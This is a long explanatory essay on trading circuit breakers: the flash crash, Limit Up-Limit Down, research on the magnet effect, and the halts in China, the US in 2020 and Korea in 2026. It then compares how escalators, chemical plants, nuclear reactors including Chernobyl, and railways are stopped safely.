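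The CFTC and SEC staff left the question open, but their figures rule out a direct effect of slow mode on most of the securities with cancelled trades. Almost 83 percent of those securities did not trade on the NYSE at all. The remaining 56 were listed on the NYSE and had cancelled trades on other exchanges. They made up 1.7 percent of all NYSE-listed securities. On Nasdaq, where slow mode did not apply, 1.4 percent of listed securities had cancelled trades.

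The gap would probably be wider if slow mode had been a disaster or a great success. But the comparison is crude, because the two exchanges list different kinds of companies and the figures count only moves of 60 percent or more, which leaves out falls like Procter & Gamble's.

Trading in Accenture shows how both sides could be right. Accenture was an NYSE stock, and the NYSE did not have to cancel any trades in it, so its one-cent trades must have happened elsewhere. Slow mode protected only the orders that stayed on the NYSE. The fund manager iShares, whose funds were among the worst hit, wanted all exchanges to follow standard rules for bypassing a market in slow mode, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Regulators went further and chose to stop trading in a stock everywhere at the same time.

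### Cancelling the worst trades

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 absurdly priced trades in 326 securities. About 70 percent of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share. The shares in the cancelled trades would have been worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices.

Exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40, a threshold they chose after the crash. For ordinary mistakes in one or a few stocks, they usually used 10 to 20 percent. Someone who had sold shares of a fund for a few cents therefore got them back, but someone who had sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 was left with the loss.

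Cancelling trades also penalises some of the traders who help end a crash. A trader who bought a fund at 15 cents and resold it at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but still have to honour the sale. A firm that expects this has less reason to buy when prices collapse. The CME cancelled no E-mini trades, and nobody asked it to, because its limits had kept prices within a range that traders could accept.

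### Why the market-wide breaker did not trip

At its lowest point the Dow was 995 points, or 9.2 percent, below the previous day's close. The first threshold under the 1998 rules was a 10 percent fall, but after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading.

To avoid another early close like that of October 1997, regulators had left the last 90 minutes of the day with much weaker protection.

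A lower threshold would have helped with only part of the crash. The S&P 500 fell about 8.5 percent, enough to trip the present 7 percent threshold. But none of the 30 stocks in the Dow had a trade cancelled, and because an index is an average, the shares of a small company or a fund can fall to a cent without moving it noticeably. The exchanges therefore needed a trigger for each security.

### From single-stock pauses to moving price bands

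In June 2010, weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a stock on every American exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The exchanges first tried these pauses on a limited scale and then extended them to almost all listed securities.

These pauses solved the problem of one exchange slowing down alone, but they still responded to trades that had already happened. If a stock fell from $30 to one cent in a single step, the one-cent trade would go through before the pause began, and somebody would have to decide whether to cancel it.

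The exchanges filed a plan for a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, in April 2011. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the plan is meant to prevent trades outside specified price bands. It combines a limit on prices with a circuit breaker that stops trading if prices stay at that limit.

The bands lie above and below a reference price, usually the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. For shares above $3, they are 5 percent either way for the more heavily traded securities, which the plan covered first, and 10 percent for the rest, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. Cheaper shares have wider bands because a move of a few cents is a large percentage of their price. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent and it has been in use for at least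 30 seconds, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel.

A share can fall a long way without a pause if it falls gradually, because the bands move with its five-minute average price. The plan's official website, LULD Plan, gives the example of a share at $25.00 with bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If bad news then pushes the price down gradually and the five-minute average reaches $24.60, the bands move to $23.37 and $25.83, and trading continues.

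Now suppose someone tries to sell a huge number of shares while the reference price is still $25.00. The sale uses up the buy orders down to $23.75. The next buyer offers $23.00, but the system marks that offer unavailable, so nobody can sell at that price. Once the cheapest shares for sale are priced at exactly $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" that lasts up to 15 seconds.

If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five. It then reopens the stock with an auction, where the price can settle well below $23.75 if buyers won't pay more.

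Like the five seconds in the E-mini, the 15 seconds give computers time to send new buy orders if the shortage of buyers is brief. If no buyers appear, the fall may reflect real news or a serious fault, and the longer pause gives people at least a chance to check. These rules would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades, because with a reference price of $40, even the wider 10 percent band would have blocked every trade below $36.

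The right width for the bands depends on the time of day, because prices normally move more around the open and the close. The original plan doubled the bands in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of trading. Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life* describes a later revision that ended the morning doubling but kept it before the close for the more heavily traded shares.

The bands also apply regardless of who is trading, so a firm with faulty software, as Knight Capital had in 2012, can still lose heavily on trades at prices within them. Because each stock or fund has its own trigger, a market-wide fall can pause hundreds of them at slightly different times, as happened on 24 August 2015.

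## Do trading halts calm a falling market?

Trading halts are hard to evaluate because they happen only on days when something has already gone wrong. As with the E-mini pause in 2010, nobody can observe how the day would have gone without the halt. Ordinary days make a poor comparison because the fall that tripped the breaker also makes prices more volatile. And when a rule works properly, every fall past the threshold triggers a halt, so there are no equally bad days without one to use as a comparison.

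Market-wide halts are also rare, so most researchers have studied limits on single shares. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found that three decades of research had produced mixed results, leaning slightly against halts. Many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before prices reached a threshold.

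### Why a halt might bring buyers back

The economists Greenwald and Stein made an influential argument for halts in 1991. As Sifat and Mohamad describe it, well-informed investors withdraw from a turbulent market because they do not know how their orders will be carried out. Suppose a fund thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it quoted at $45. It would buy on a calm day, but in a panic the quote may be out of date by the time the order arrives, and the fund might pay $41 or $53. It could set a maximum price, but then its order might go through only because worse news had arrived.

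If enough funds hold back from buying, the price falls further than the news justifies. A halt gives them time to place orders, and a reopening auction lets them all trade at one price.

This argument applies only when buyers stay away because they are uncertain about orders. If they can see reliable prices and think the shares are worth less, a halt just delays the fall in price.

### Why traders might sell before a halt

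The main theoretical objection to halts is the magnet effect, in which investors' fear of being locked in speeds up the fall towards the threshold. Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994, and Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. Some investors, such as a fund that owes its customers cash by the evening, have to trade whatever the price. Normally the fund would spread its sales over the day to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt looks likely, it sells early, and several funds doing this can trigger the halt.

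Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the effect can arise even if nobody faces such a deadline. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) sets out the basic model, in which two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, for example 0.07 for 7 percent.

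While the market is open, the optimists can manage their debts by selling some shares whenever the price drops, but they cannot do this once it closes. An investor who has $100 and borrows another $100 holds $200 of shares, and will lose everything if the price halves before trading resumes. The investors in the model have logarithmic utility, which means they will not accept any chance of losing everything. The optimists therefore have to repay all their loans by the time the market closes.

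When a halt closes the market, optimists who had borrowed from pessimists must sell shares to them. The pessimists will move all their money into shares only at a price that matches their own view, so they alone determine the price at that moment, however little of the market's wealth they hold.

Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. While the market is open, the price is roughly an average of the two, weighted by wealth. If the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the share trades at about $99, and an imminent closure would lower it to $90, a fall of about $9. If they own half, it trades at about $95 and would fall only about $5. The fall is larger when the pessimists own little of the wealth.

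The optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. As the price gets closer to it, bad news lowers the price in two ways. The shares are worth less, and a closure becomes more likely, which prompts the optimists to repay more of their loans. This makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold.

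The model's breaker stops trading, which makes very large price swings within a day less common but medium-sized swings more common. A halt harms people who need to sell shares to reduce a risk they cannot bear, but it can protect people from bets based on mistaken beliefs. Chen and colleagues find that investors' overall welfare can fall or rise, depending on which of these motives for trading matters more.

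The model also implies that an exchange will underestimate how often its breaker will trip if it chooses the threshold by counting how often prices fell that far before it had a breaker. This is because the breaker itself makes such falls more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. As the distance shrank, trading volume and volatility rose, and returns became more skewed towards large losses. Volatility also rose more steeply close to the threshold.

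These results fit the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile with or without a breaker. The steeper rise near the threshold is better evidence, because general fear is less likely to intensify at that point, but it comes from very few days. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the S&P 500 had fallen as much as 6 percent on only five days since Limit Up-Limit Down began, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020.

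### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45 percent in three months the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached 7 percent in less than seven minutes. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days in which the stock market lost more than 10 percent of its value.

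Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second records of Chinese index futures from before and during those four days. They also examined a control period when no breaker was in force but the index moved far enough to have tripped one. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In the control period, the distance to the same level made no significant difference. With the breaker in force, demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly.

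Jian and colleagues did not find the rise in ordinary volatility near the threshold that Chen's model predicts. The disagreement may be partly due to measurement, because they removed sudden jumps from their measure of volatility and analysed them separately.

The control period makes this study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. Still, the breaker tripped on only two days, and the researchers assume no major economic news arrived while it was in force. If investors had fresh reasons to sell that week, the study overestimates the breaker's effect. But the single minute of trading on 7 January is hard to explain by news about Chinese companies. A rush to sell before the market closed for the day is a more natural explanation, although sell orders that built up during the halt could have caused the same fall.

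The thresholds were also only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors had 15 minutes to consider that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The American halts of 1997 had the same weakness, and the MWCB Working Group notes that it may have added to the selling. Chen argues that China should have chosen wider thresholds than the United States because its share prices normally move more.

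### The four American halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold on four days.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Every halt was followed by a further fall that day, though not always immediately. On 9 March the index recovered to 5.5 percent below the previous close before falling again. On 16 March it was lower when trading resumed and then recovered, but the morning halt could not prevent a reaction to afternoon news. The index dropped in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August.

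At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA worked with advisers from asset managers and trading firms to study the days when trading halted. Their MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted share prices changed less from second to second after trading resumed. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In the first three halts, the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as much trading as the opening auctions in January, which suggests that buyers and sellers had not left the market.

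The evidence that the halts did no harm is stronger than the evidence that they calmed the market. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so some calming was likely even without a halt. The group also describes a larger effect in its conclusions than in its detailed results. It concludes that volatility settled near January levels, but the detailed results show this only for exchange-traded products. For other shares, volatility settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

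The working group also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7 percent, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching 13 percent. It also argued that prices could not have been tied to the 7 percent threshold if they kept falling after the halt.

This last argument does not address the theory, which is about how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they settle afterwards. The three morning halts offer little evidence about the speed of the fall. Index futures had already dropped to their 5 percent overnight limit, so shares were bound to open sharply lower, and on 16 March prices took one second to reach the threshold.

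Only 18 March provides a proper test. The index began to drop at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach a 7 percent loss. Between 12:50 and 12:55, just before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most kinds of securities. This is evidence against the idea that traders rush to get out of the market before a halt, but it comes from a single afternoon.

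Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the same month as the index neared the threshold, and concluded that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. His conclusion is compatible with the working group's finding of no harm, but it weakens the case for stopping trading at 7 percent. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee had suggested raising the threshold back to 10 percent, citing China's experience. The working group saw no need for the change because the index had fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962.

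The working group's predecessor found a fault in the futures market. It recommended that the CME let futures fall 7 percent overnight instead of 5 and, after a halt, reopen them five minutes before shares. The CME made both changes in October 2020. Share investors can now see a fresh futures price before they decide what to do, which is the kind of information Greenwald and Stein thought buyers lacked.

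### Thousands of short interruptions in Europe

European exchanges offer a much larger sample because they briefly interrupt trading in individual securities. These volatility interruptions stop continuous trading when the next trade would fall outside a set range around a reference price. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 of them on two major venues.

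He found no magnet effect. As prices approached the limit, trading slowed, traders placed less aggressive orders and volatility declined. The price even tended to turn back up before interruptions caused by falling prices. The results were the same whether there was more or less high-frequency trading.

Some of the limits were public and others secret, but the pattern was the same for both. If traders had been rushing to sell before a limit they could see, the effect should have been stronger for the public limits.

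Clapham's results are strong evidence that short interruptions in single securities do not cause a rush, at least on these two venues, but they are weaker evidence about market-wide halts. A trader who can't trade one share can still trade others or hedge with index futures, while a market-wide halt prevents most of those trades too.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea had more market-wide halts in 2026 than the United States has had since 1988. Its exchange stops all share trading on its main market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main index, falls more than 8 percent from the previous close. It also has a milder measure, a sidecar like the one the NYSE dropped in 1999. When KOSPI 200 futures rise or fall at least 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program buying after a rise, or program selling after a fall, for five minutes (Lee, *Korea's sidecar system faces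 test as triggers hit record high*, 2026). Futures trading and individual investors' ordinary orders continue.

The exchange introduced its circuit breaker in 2000 and used it six times before 2026. The halt on 6 November was the tenth of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That total may be one too low, because the count seems to leave out a halt in July. Lee reports circuit breakers on both 28 and 29 July, but The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) calls the one on 29 July the eighth of the year, and the seventh was on 13 July.

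Sidecars became routine on the KOSPI, which had three in 2025 and 43 in 2026 by 30 July, or on nearly one trading day in three. It had 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. Sidecars also trip on sharp rises, so not all of them marked a falling market. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports one such case on 28 October.

#### What happened after the halts

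The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of the 12 halts that came before the one on 13 July, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). After one halt in March 2026, it rose 9.6 percent.

The pattern did not hold in July. On 7 July the KOSPI recovered part of its loss after the halt and closed 4.9 percent down, but it lost another 5.4 percent the next day. The day after the 13 July halt, it fell more than 5 percent during trading. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after triggering sidecars and then triggered the circuit breaker as well.

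Share prices often recover a little after a very steep fall, whether or not trading is halted, so the rebounds don't show what effect the halts had. The further falls don't show this either, but they do show that a 20-minute pause cannot be relied on to end a sell-off.

On 6 November, the circuit breaker tripped before the sidecar, which is unusual. It tripped about three minutes after the market opened, and the sidecar followed at 9:34, shortly after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The sidecar could not have come first, because exchange rules described by DigitalToday prevent it from tripping in the first five minutes of trading. A milder measure like the sidecar is of little use as a first response if it becomes available only after the market has fallen far enough to trip the circuit breaker.

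Over a longer period, the halts did not hold prices up. The KOSPI closed at 8,411 on 26 June, after a halt earlier that day, according to Financial News' *Even the Enforcement Decree Was Amended to Open Up ETFs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the index was at 4,211, about half its June close, on the morning of 23 November, when a sidecar tripped for the second session in a row.

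#### Leveraged funds and an overheated market

Many in the industry blamed the sharp swings on leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to deliver a multiple of an asset's daily return. Fourteen such funds, each tied to the chipmaker Samsung Electronics or its rival SK hynix, began trading in Seoul on 27 May. Five of the year's first seven circuit breakers came after the end of May.

AMRO, a research office that monitors Asian economies, explains how these funds add to a fall. A fund that holds $100 of investors' money and promises twice a share's daily return needs $200 of exposure to the share. If the share falls 8 percent, the exposure shrinks to $184 and the investors' money to $84. The fund now needs twice $84, or $168, of exposure, so it must sell $16. In general, a fund that promises L times the daily return must trade L(L − 1) times its assets times the day's return. It buys after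 rises and sells after falls, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

On peak days, these funds accounted for about 40 percent of trading on the KOSPI, although their assets were worth less than 1 percent of the two chipmakers' value. AMRO calls the evidence on the funds' effect on volatility mixed, because investors in leveraged funds often buy after a fall, which partly offsets the funds' own sales. The funds' role in the two falls is also uncertain because they usually adjust their holdings near the close, but the halt on 29 July began at 12:31 p.m. and the one on 6 November at 9:03 a.m. Any contribution from the funds would have come mainly through other traders, who can predict the afternoon's sales and sell ahead of them.

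The government tried to reduce demand for the funds. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026), published on 16 July, suspended new listings and banned advertising. It also raised the minimum deposit for new investments from 10 million to 30 million won, all in cash. According to Chmiel's *Korea Cut Leveraged ETF Trading by 94%* (2026), daily turnover in the funds fell 94 percent after the cash requirement rose.

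For a while this seemed to work. On 23 September, Im reported that no sidecar had tripped that month (*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). But on 15 October the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ index both fell more than 8 percent and tripped their circuit breakers (Xinhua, *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct*, 2026). The November falls followed losses on Wall Street and worries about the AI industry.

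The leveraged funds therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although they may have made the summer worse. The drop in turnover does not rule out their influence in the autumn, because a fund has to adjust its holdings every day even if few people are trading its shares.

The economist Shin Se-don told Lee that some correction was inevitable because the market had overheated. This is plausible, since the KOSPI rose from around 5,000 in early February to near 8,900 on the eve of the June halt. If he is right, the halts interrupted a fall that would have happened anyway, so whether prices recovered is not a fair test of the halts.

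#### A threshold that no longer fits the market

Critics of the sidecar told Lee that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and that traders may rush to sell before it is triggered. They offered no measurements of either effect. According to 박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, the Korea Exchange defends the sidecar as a way to keep sharp moves in futures from spreading to the share market, but is open to improving it.

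A stronger criticism is that the safeguard triggers on nearly a third of trading days, so it is no longer reserved for emergencies. The American sidecar had the same problem in 1997 because its trigger was a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage move as the index rose. Korea's trigger is a percentage, so growth in the index does not affect it, but the exchange has kept the same rules since 2001 while daily price swings have become much larger. The 5 percent trigger was still in force on 23 November.

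### Ways to weaken the magnet effect

Chen's advice to set the threshold in proportion to how much prices normally move would address the Korean problem. A 5 percent fall may signal an emergency if such falls are rare, but it is a poor reason to stop trading if they happen every week. However, an exchange that widens its thresholds whenever the market becomes more volatile could weaken its protection just as a crisis develops, so it would have to base them on price movements over a long enough period.

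Another approach is to trigger halts by volatility instead of price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which the existence of a price threshold draws the price towards it. A volatility threshold reduced the extra volatility that the price threshold caused. This makes sense, because a slow, orderly fall would not bring a volatility halt any closer, so investors would have no reason to rush to sell. But panic selling raises volatility too, so traders might still race to beat the halt. The proposal needs a test in a real market.

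Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. The CME's Stop Logic already does something like this for cascades of stop-loss orders. In 1992 Madhavan proposed a trigger based on the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The market would then switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping, so investors could still get prices and trade, though less often.

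Price bands restrict trading less than a full halt does. In Hong Kong, when a major stock is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues within a fixed band for five minutes. The moving bands of Limit Up-Limit Down work similarly. Investors have less reason to panic if they can still sell within the band or expect it to move soon. A limit fixed for the whole day does not offer this reassurance, because it can trap sellers for hours once the price reaches it.

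Exchanges could also keep their thresholds secret, so that traders would not know exactly when to rush to sell. Clapham's results give little reason to do this, since public limits did no more harm than secret ones. Secrecy might help more with long halts, but traders would still guess, and some would start selling earlier. Secrecy would also undermine the Brady Report's hope that planned halts would make funds more cautious.

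### Short halts and long halts

The length of the halt may explain much of the apparent conflict between Chen's model and Clapham's data. In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, so investors with borrowed money cannot react to news for hours. A brief pause in trading one share exposes them to much less risk, which fits how the traders in Clapham's data behaved.

The evidence supports short pauses in trading a single security fairly well. They do not seem to cause a rush to sell, and the E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause in 2010 suggests that they can help when the order book has nearly emptied. An unnecessary pause does little harm.

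The case for market-wide halts of 15 or 20 minutes is weaker. In March 2020 they did no visible damage, and they gave exchanges and investors time to prepare for an orderly reopening. But neither the American nor the Korean halts provide good evidence that they change where prices end up. An exchange that uses such halts needs a threshold high enough to keep them rare.

Closing the market for the rest of the day carries the greatest risk of causing a rush to sell, especially when the market can come close to the closing threshold on an ordinary bad day. China's experience is the clearest example. Such a closure may still be right when trading has broken down so badly that prices mean little, as they did at times in 1987. The American threshold for closing, a 20 percent fall, has never been reached, so nobody knows how traders would behave as the market approached it. But it is much further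 from the threshold for the first halt than China's was. When the S&P 500 reached its lowest point on 16 March 2020, it was still almost eight percentage points short of a closure.

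## How do other industries stop a machine, and when is stopping dangerous?

Halting trading on an exchange may trap investors in losing positions, but it does not cause a physical accident. Many physical machines are harder to stop safely. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and a train that stops in a tunnel may leave its passengers in smoke.

Perez sorts stops by what makes them difficult. An escalator needs only a simple stop, because it is generally safe once it stands still. A process plant, such as an oil refinery, needs a sequenced shutdown, in which its parts stop in a set order. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train changes what is safe for the others. Perez's fourth type covers AI agents, which can combine all these difficulties.

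### Simple stops

An escalator can stop in more than one way. Perez describes a "glide stop" for routine use, which slows the steps to a halt within 60 inches so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps at once, which can make people fall.

Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. We cannot tell from one death how many falls the policy had prevented, but it clearly slowed rescue.

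Engineers who design industrial machinery choose between three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine in the same way but leaves the power on, so that a robot arm, for instance, can keep holding its load.

Cutting the power can be slower or more dangerous than leaving it on. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes without power, while its motor could have braked it in seconds. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when the current fails. Emergency stops still normally end with the power off (category 0 or 1), because a fault could make a machine that has power start moving again.

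### Sequenced shutdowns

#### Process plants

Suppose a chemical plant mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react. A pump circulates cooling water around the tank, and a stirrer spreads the heat evenly. If someone cuts all the power, the pump and stirrer stop, but the liquids already in the tank keep reacting. The mixture heats up, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. Pressure builds until a relief valve releases gas or the tank bursts. A safer shutdown would stop the supply of fresh liquid but keep the pump and stirrer running until the tank had cooled.

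Plants have several layers of protection in case one fails. According to Perez, operators respond to alarms, automatic systems shut the plant down, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if those steps are not enough.

The need to shut down in sequence also affects who may order a stop. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but American federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a hazardous plant to "qualified operators". A worker who sees the danger first has only the right to refuse dangerous work. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Even when an American court halts work at a dangerous workplace, it must allow the people needed for an orderly shutdown to stay.

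#### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor produces power through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons. An emergency shutdown, or scram, usually pushes neutron-absorbing rods into the core to end the chain reaction. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), a set of common requirements from an association of European nuclear regulators, calls for at least two different shutdown systems, one of which must work within four to six seconds. Designers must also assume in their safety analysis that the most effective control rod gets stuck.

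A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction, but the radioactive material left behind keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power and then falls. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after a scram and about 15 a day later. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

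WENRA therefore requires reactors to be able to remove decay heat even if the plant loses outside power. It also requires safety systems to work without operator action for the first 30 minutes after something goes wrong. If a design needs someone to act sooner, the plant's owner must justify this and have staff practise the procedure regularly in a full simulator. Operators may still step in earlier if they see a reason to.

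WENRA's 30-minute rule is meant to give control-room staff enough time to understand the situation and choose the right action. Thirty minutes is a round number, and a confusing accident could take longer to diagnose. But the rule is based on the time people need to decide, and it requires automatic systems to cover that time, whereas a 15-minute trading halt gives people a fixed period whether or not they can decide within it.

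#### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a turbine test, an operator pressed the shutdown button of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Power then rose sharply and destroyed the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains how pressing the button could have contributed to this.

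Each control rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. When the rod was all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started to move down and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the chain reaction there sped up before the absorbing section could reach it. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

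This would usually have mattered little, because many of the rods would already have been partly inserted, but that night the crew had withdrawn almost all of them. The core was so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, so absorbing neutrons at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. Any extra heat turned more of the cooling water into steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, and the reaction sped up further.

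The IAEA's advisers were not certain what started the surge. They thought steam had probably begun to build up as the cooling pumps slowed, and that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". But they argued that the exact cause hardly mattered, because a shutdown system that could cause such an accident was unacceptable.

An earlier automatic shutdown might have been no better. The crew had disabled a mechanism that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, which happened 36 seconds before the operator pressed the button. In 1986 the advisers wrote that this mechanism would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought it might have destroyed the reactor sooner, because it would have inserted the same rods.

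Engineers had discovered the defect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes but never made them, apparently because people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Chernobyl crew probably did not know how close they were to those conditions. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

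The advisers still criticised the operators, especially for changing the test plan on the spot. But they gave much more weight to the design than they had in 1986, when Soviet experts blamed the staff almost entirely. After the accident, engineers changed the rods, made the scram faster and put the missing figure on a display in the control room.

### Networked stops

#### Railways

A stopped train is an obstacle for the train behind it. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book from London's Metropolitan Railway, which required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. The next train set them off, and its driver had to stop. Today a crew can clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied and set the signals to danger.

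Japan's railways learned from deadly accidents that no single rule about stopping suits every case. Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, an engineer's case study, describes a crash in Tokyo in May 1962. A freight train ran a red signal and derailed, and a passenger train hit it, injuring only 25 people. Passengers then opened the doors with emergency handles, which the railway had installed because a fire in 1951 had killed 106 people trapped in a train. Many were walking along the neighbouring track when another train arrived, almost six minutes after the collision. In all, 160 people died. Nearby signal staff had been too busy confirming and reporting the accident to stop that train.

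Before the Mikawashima accident, the railway told crews not to stop unless they absolutely had to. After it, the railway told them to stop at once after any accident. Ten years later, a dining car caught fire on a night express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The crew followed the rule and stopped, according to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. They could not put the fire out, and the power failed while they were trying to uncouple the burning car. Carbon monoxide killed 30 people.

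In 1969, the driver of another burning express had kept going until it was out of the same tunnel, and nobody was hurt. After the 1972 fire, the railway changed its rule again, telling drivers to leave a tunnel before stopping. That isn't always possible. When a freight shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, the plan was to drive on to England, but the driver had to stop 19 kilometres in because of a warning of a serious fault. Everyone on board survived.

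Passenger alarms have changed for the same reason. Pulling the cord on an older British train applied the brakes wherever the train was. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail*, a current standard, lets the driver continue to a safe place. The train stops automatically only if it is at a platform or the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. On the London Underground's Central line, the alarm similarly applies the brakes if any part of the train is beside a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can help and passengers can get out.

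On 25 August 2013, this arrangement stopped a train in almost the right place. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes how smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train as it was leaving the platform. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres, with part of its front car in the tunnel.

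The doors stayed locked. Opening them all could have let passengers in the front car step into the tunnel beside a live rail, so the rules required the driver to investigate first. Passengers shouted over the intercom that there was a fire, but the driver thought they meant a fight. The control room had received a report of a burning smell at the previous station, but nobody there told the driver.

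About 100 seconds after the train stopped, the first passenger climbed out between two cars. Around a dozen others, including children, followed over the next two minutes. The driver opened the doors along the platform just under four minutes after the stop. There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury. RAIB found that people had become frightened because the doors stayed shut and they saw no staff and heard no announcement. The stop had worked as designed, and most of the train was beside a platform, but passengers had no way of knowing they were safe.

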